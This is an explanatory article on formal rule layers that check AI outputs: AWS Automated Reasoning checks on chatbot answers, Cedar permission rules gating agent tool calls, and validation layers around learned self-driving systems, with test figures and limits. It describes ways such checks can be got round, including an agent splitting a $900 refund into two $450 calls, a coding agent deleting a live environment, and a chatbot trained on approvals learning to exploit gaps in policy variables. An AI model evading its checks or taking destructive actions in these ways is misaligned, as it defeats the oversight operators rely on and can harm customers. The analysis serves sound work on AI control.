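Entry to the park costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half the fee with credits, which come in packs of five. Each credit is worth a dollar and costs 60 cents, but using credits cuts the senior discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot about visiting in the low season, and it replies that $35.40 isn't enough.

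1. Beforehand, a language model translates the policy into variables, such as isLowSeason, and logical rules that connect them.
2. People can review the rules in logic or in structured English, and test them with sample questions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes an automatic report that links each rule to the sentences behind it, for experts who don't read logic. An and colleagues treat human review as optional.
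3. When the chatbot answers, several language models separately translate the exchange into premises (a senior, low season, $35.40) and a claim (no entry). If they disagree too much, the service reports the answer as ambiguous.
4. A solver compares the claim with the rules. The claim is "valid" if the rules and premises force it to be true, "invalid" if they force it to be false, and "satisfiable" if they leave it open.
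5. The customer's own software decides whether to send, rewrite or withhold the answer, because the service only reports its findings.

Here the result was "satisfiable". The visitor would pay $35.75 without credits but $35.34 with 15 credits. Two Claude models that An and colleagues tried missed this and judged the chatbot's answer correct.

However, the solver's result depends on the reading of "final expense" written into the formal rules, which apply tax only to the money the visitor spends. If the park also taxes the part of the fee covered by credits, the total is $35.94 and the chatbot was right. Only someone who knows what the park intended can say which reading is correct.

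Rules can also be too weak to catch a wrong answer. In one of AWS's examples, full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. If a chatbot told someone with six months' service that they qualified, that rule alone wouldn't contradict the answer, because it gives one way to qualify without ruling out others. The designer has to add a second rule specifying who doesn't qualify.

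### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) puts its main claim in the title. An and colleagues report 99.4% for a measure they call soundness, which is 1 minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions. They tested 563 answers three times each:

| | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 |
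| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

The service wrongly approved ten answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives it a score of 99.4%, but a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The service approved only 15% of the good answers, and 42.4% of its decisions were correct. About one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, compared with about one in 13 for a panel of three language-model judges, but the panel approved more than twice as many good answers. An and colleagues argue that in finance or healthcare a wrong approval is far worse than passing a question to a person. That is reasonable, but a company using the service at this setting would still need another way to handle most of its good answers.

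Nobody had reviewed the formal policies in that test. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of review raised the share of good answers that the checker approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The test included only 18 bad answers, and a checker that wrongly approves 15% of bad answers on average would still approve none of 18 about one time in 20.

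The review found errors in the translation and gaps in the original policy. The first translation ruled out refunds for everyone who missed a flight that operated, although a later passage in the policy makes an exception for passengers who were denied boarding. The policy also left unclear whether passengers who travelled after a five-hour delay could claim.

The check covers only what its variables represent. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a student's claim to a homework extension based on a fake doctor's note might pass as valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. The service also doesn't detect off-topic answers. Whether the chatbot is useful to the customer still depends on its prompt and training.

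### Permission rules for agents

AWS's rule layer for agents, on general release since March 2026 according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), controls actions instead of answers. Like AgentSpec, it works outside the model. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call unless a rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Engineers write the rules in Cedar, an authorisation language:

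```
permit(principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
```

In words, the agent may issue refunds of less than $500.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers verified the engine that applies such rules. They wrote a compact model of it in Lean and proved, among other things, that a matching "forbid" always overrides a "permit". Customers run a separate, much longer program written in Rust, so the developers feed millions of random inputs to both the model and the program and compare the results. They found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 more through random testing, including some in the parser, which has no Lean model.

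The proofs apply to the engine, not to the rules that customers write. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise warns, about a similar system, that if a policy omits a condition, enforcement can't recover what its writer intended. Cedar also ignores any rule that produces an error when it runs, so a misspelt field name in a "forbid" rule could remove the ban. A validator catches such mistakes if engineers run it first.

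A language model can draft Cedar rules from English, and software then looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other. The software can also compare two versions of a rule. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products, and an engineer adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 units. The new rule gives the discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, so the software reports it as more permissive, although the added condition makes it look stricter. Engineers can therefore learn what an edit does before anyone uses it, which they can't do with a retrained network. But these checks wouldn't catch a draft that says $5,000 when the manager meant $500, because the rule is still consistent.

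The symbols in a rule vary in how well they are grounded. In the discount example, the customer's tier comes from an identity token that the model can't alter, while the product types come from the model's own request. If the model leaves "limited edition" off the list, the rule allows the discount. A designer can prevent this by having the tool look up the product in a catalogue.

Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so an agent could get round the $500 limit by splitting a $900 refund into two of $450. InfoQ (2026) observes that the limits teams want often concern sequences, such as getting approval first or staying under a running total. Dogwood, a newer language compatible with Cedar, can express these limits. Its rules can use only the history of a single session, as AWS's *Temporal policies* explains, so a monthly limit per customer needs a record kept elsewhere.

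An agent with broad permissions can do a lot of damage without breaking any rule. Tan recounts that in late 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had autonomous access to a live AWS environment, tried to fix a routine problem by deleting and recreating the environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. A permission layer could have blocked the deletion only if someone had thought to withhold permission to delete the environment.

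### Written limits around a learned driver

Mobileye, which makes driving systems, has promoted a formal safety model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety since the late 2010s, as Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) reported. One of its rules sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the following car's speed and u is the speed of the car in front. The following car takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres. If the designer assumes that the car in front can brake at no more than 6, the distance drops to 32 metres. The formula is exact,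 but the designer has to choose ρ, a, b and B, and the car's sensors have to measure the speeds. The formula also doesn't give the car a goal of travelling anywhere.

Waymo's robotaxis use a learned driver and a separate validation layer that verifies the trajectories the driver proposes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large models trained to produce "safe, comfortable, and compliant" driving, and smaller models that learn from them and run in the car.

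A product brief from NVIDIA (2025) describes a similar design. An end-to-end network produces a driving plan directly from sensor data. Guardrails either pass that plan to the controls or switch to a fallback plan from a conventional system with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. The fallback is needed because a car at speed must still be controlled when the network's plan is rejected. According to NVIDIA, the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end driving system with a conventional safety system in this way.

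Some developers also want to check whether vehicles obey traffic law. Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, reports a demonstration by Oxford Semantic Technologies and the software venture Ignite by FORVIA HELLA, in which a reasoning engine compares a vehicle's behaviour with machine-readable traffic rules. Translating the law into such rules is hard. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which describes a system for turning English requirements into temporal logic, reports 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered benchmarks, but finds that missing vocabulary is the main obstacle with driving law. A rule about giving way to an ambulance, for example, needs a symbol for an ambulance on an emergency call, and the car then has to recognise one.

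By 2026 the self-driving industry was relying more on end-to-end learning. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but NVIDIA sells end-to-end models, and its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, Marco Pavone, acknowledged in an NVIDIA announcement that such systems rule out the traditional method of designing and verifying a vehicle part by part. At both companies, a learned model now proposes the driving plan, and a separate safety layer mainly checks it.

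### The four questions

| System | Can the designer write the goal down? | Do the symbols mean what the designer means? | Does the text decide what the system does? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | Policy facts, but not helpfulness | Language models translate; people may review | Only if the customer's software acts on the findings | Most good answers unapproved in the main test; 5 to 15 seconds per answer |
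| Cedar rules for agents | Permissions, but not the task | Reliable for identity; weaker for details the model supplies | Yes, for which calls get through the gateway | Little computation; useful calls lost if rules are too strict |
| Learned driver with checks | Distances and some traffic law, but not good driving | Depends on perception | It can reject a plan but doesn't choose the manoeuvre | A second system to build; possible needless braking |
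| End-to-end driver alone | Only through training | No written rules to ground | No | No second system, but verification is harder |

The written parts of these products hold facts, permissions and limits, while the broader aim stays in a prompt, in training or with the person giving instructions. A robotaxi's destination is a partial exception, because the passenger enters an exact address, which is as explicit a goal as "parcel 17 at bay 4". But the address doesn't determine whether saving a minute justifies a tight merge. That kind of priority may come from a component that interprets the scene. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a slower layer that can make the planner more cautious or more willing to give way, but doesn't directly control steering or braking.

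This sample is small and leaves out ordinary scheduling and route-planning software, which has long had explicit objectives. But it fits the common industrial design of a network surrounded by rule-enforcing code. Chiatti and colleagues consider assurances the hardest thing to provide for that design.

### Limits of the deployment evidence

Most of the evidence comes from the companies selling the products. AWS says in its launch announcement that its work with the consultancy PwC on power outages brings faster responses and better accuracy, but gives no figures. An and colleagues are much more open about their system's weaknesses, but their test data aren't public. They also made many of the bad answers by mechanically altering good ones, and real chatbot errors may be harder to catch.

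Driving has more outside scrutiny, though little of it isolates the written rules. The CLA won a Euro NCAP safety award, but the award is for the whole car. TÜV SÜD, a testing company, certified Mobileye's safety approach in May 2026, according to Mobileye's *AV Safety*, but the certificate doesn't show how often the cars crash. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Axios. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company has tried to prove that its cars are statistically safer than human drivers. Even an independent crash rate would combine the effects of the sensors, the learned driver, the choice of roads and the validation layer. To isolate the validation layer's effect, a company could record every plan the layer rejected and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed that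 plan.

Ordinary use is also a weak test of the rules, because a chatbot that answers customers isn't normally trained to get past its checker. The closest these systems come to such training is An and colleagues' revision loop, in which a language model uses the solver's feedback to rewrite a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds raised the share of answers approved by the same checker from 9% to 46%.

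A better test used 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, the service approved an answer to one of them. The panel of language-model judges approved answers to nine, and three other judges each approved answers to all 14. That is encouraging, but the rewriting model learned nothing from one question to the next. If a company rewarded its chatbot for approvals during training, as Tan rewarded a model for verified programs, the chatbot could learn to rely on details that the policy has no variable for, such as whether a doctor's note is fake.
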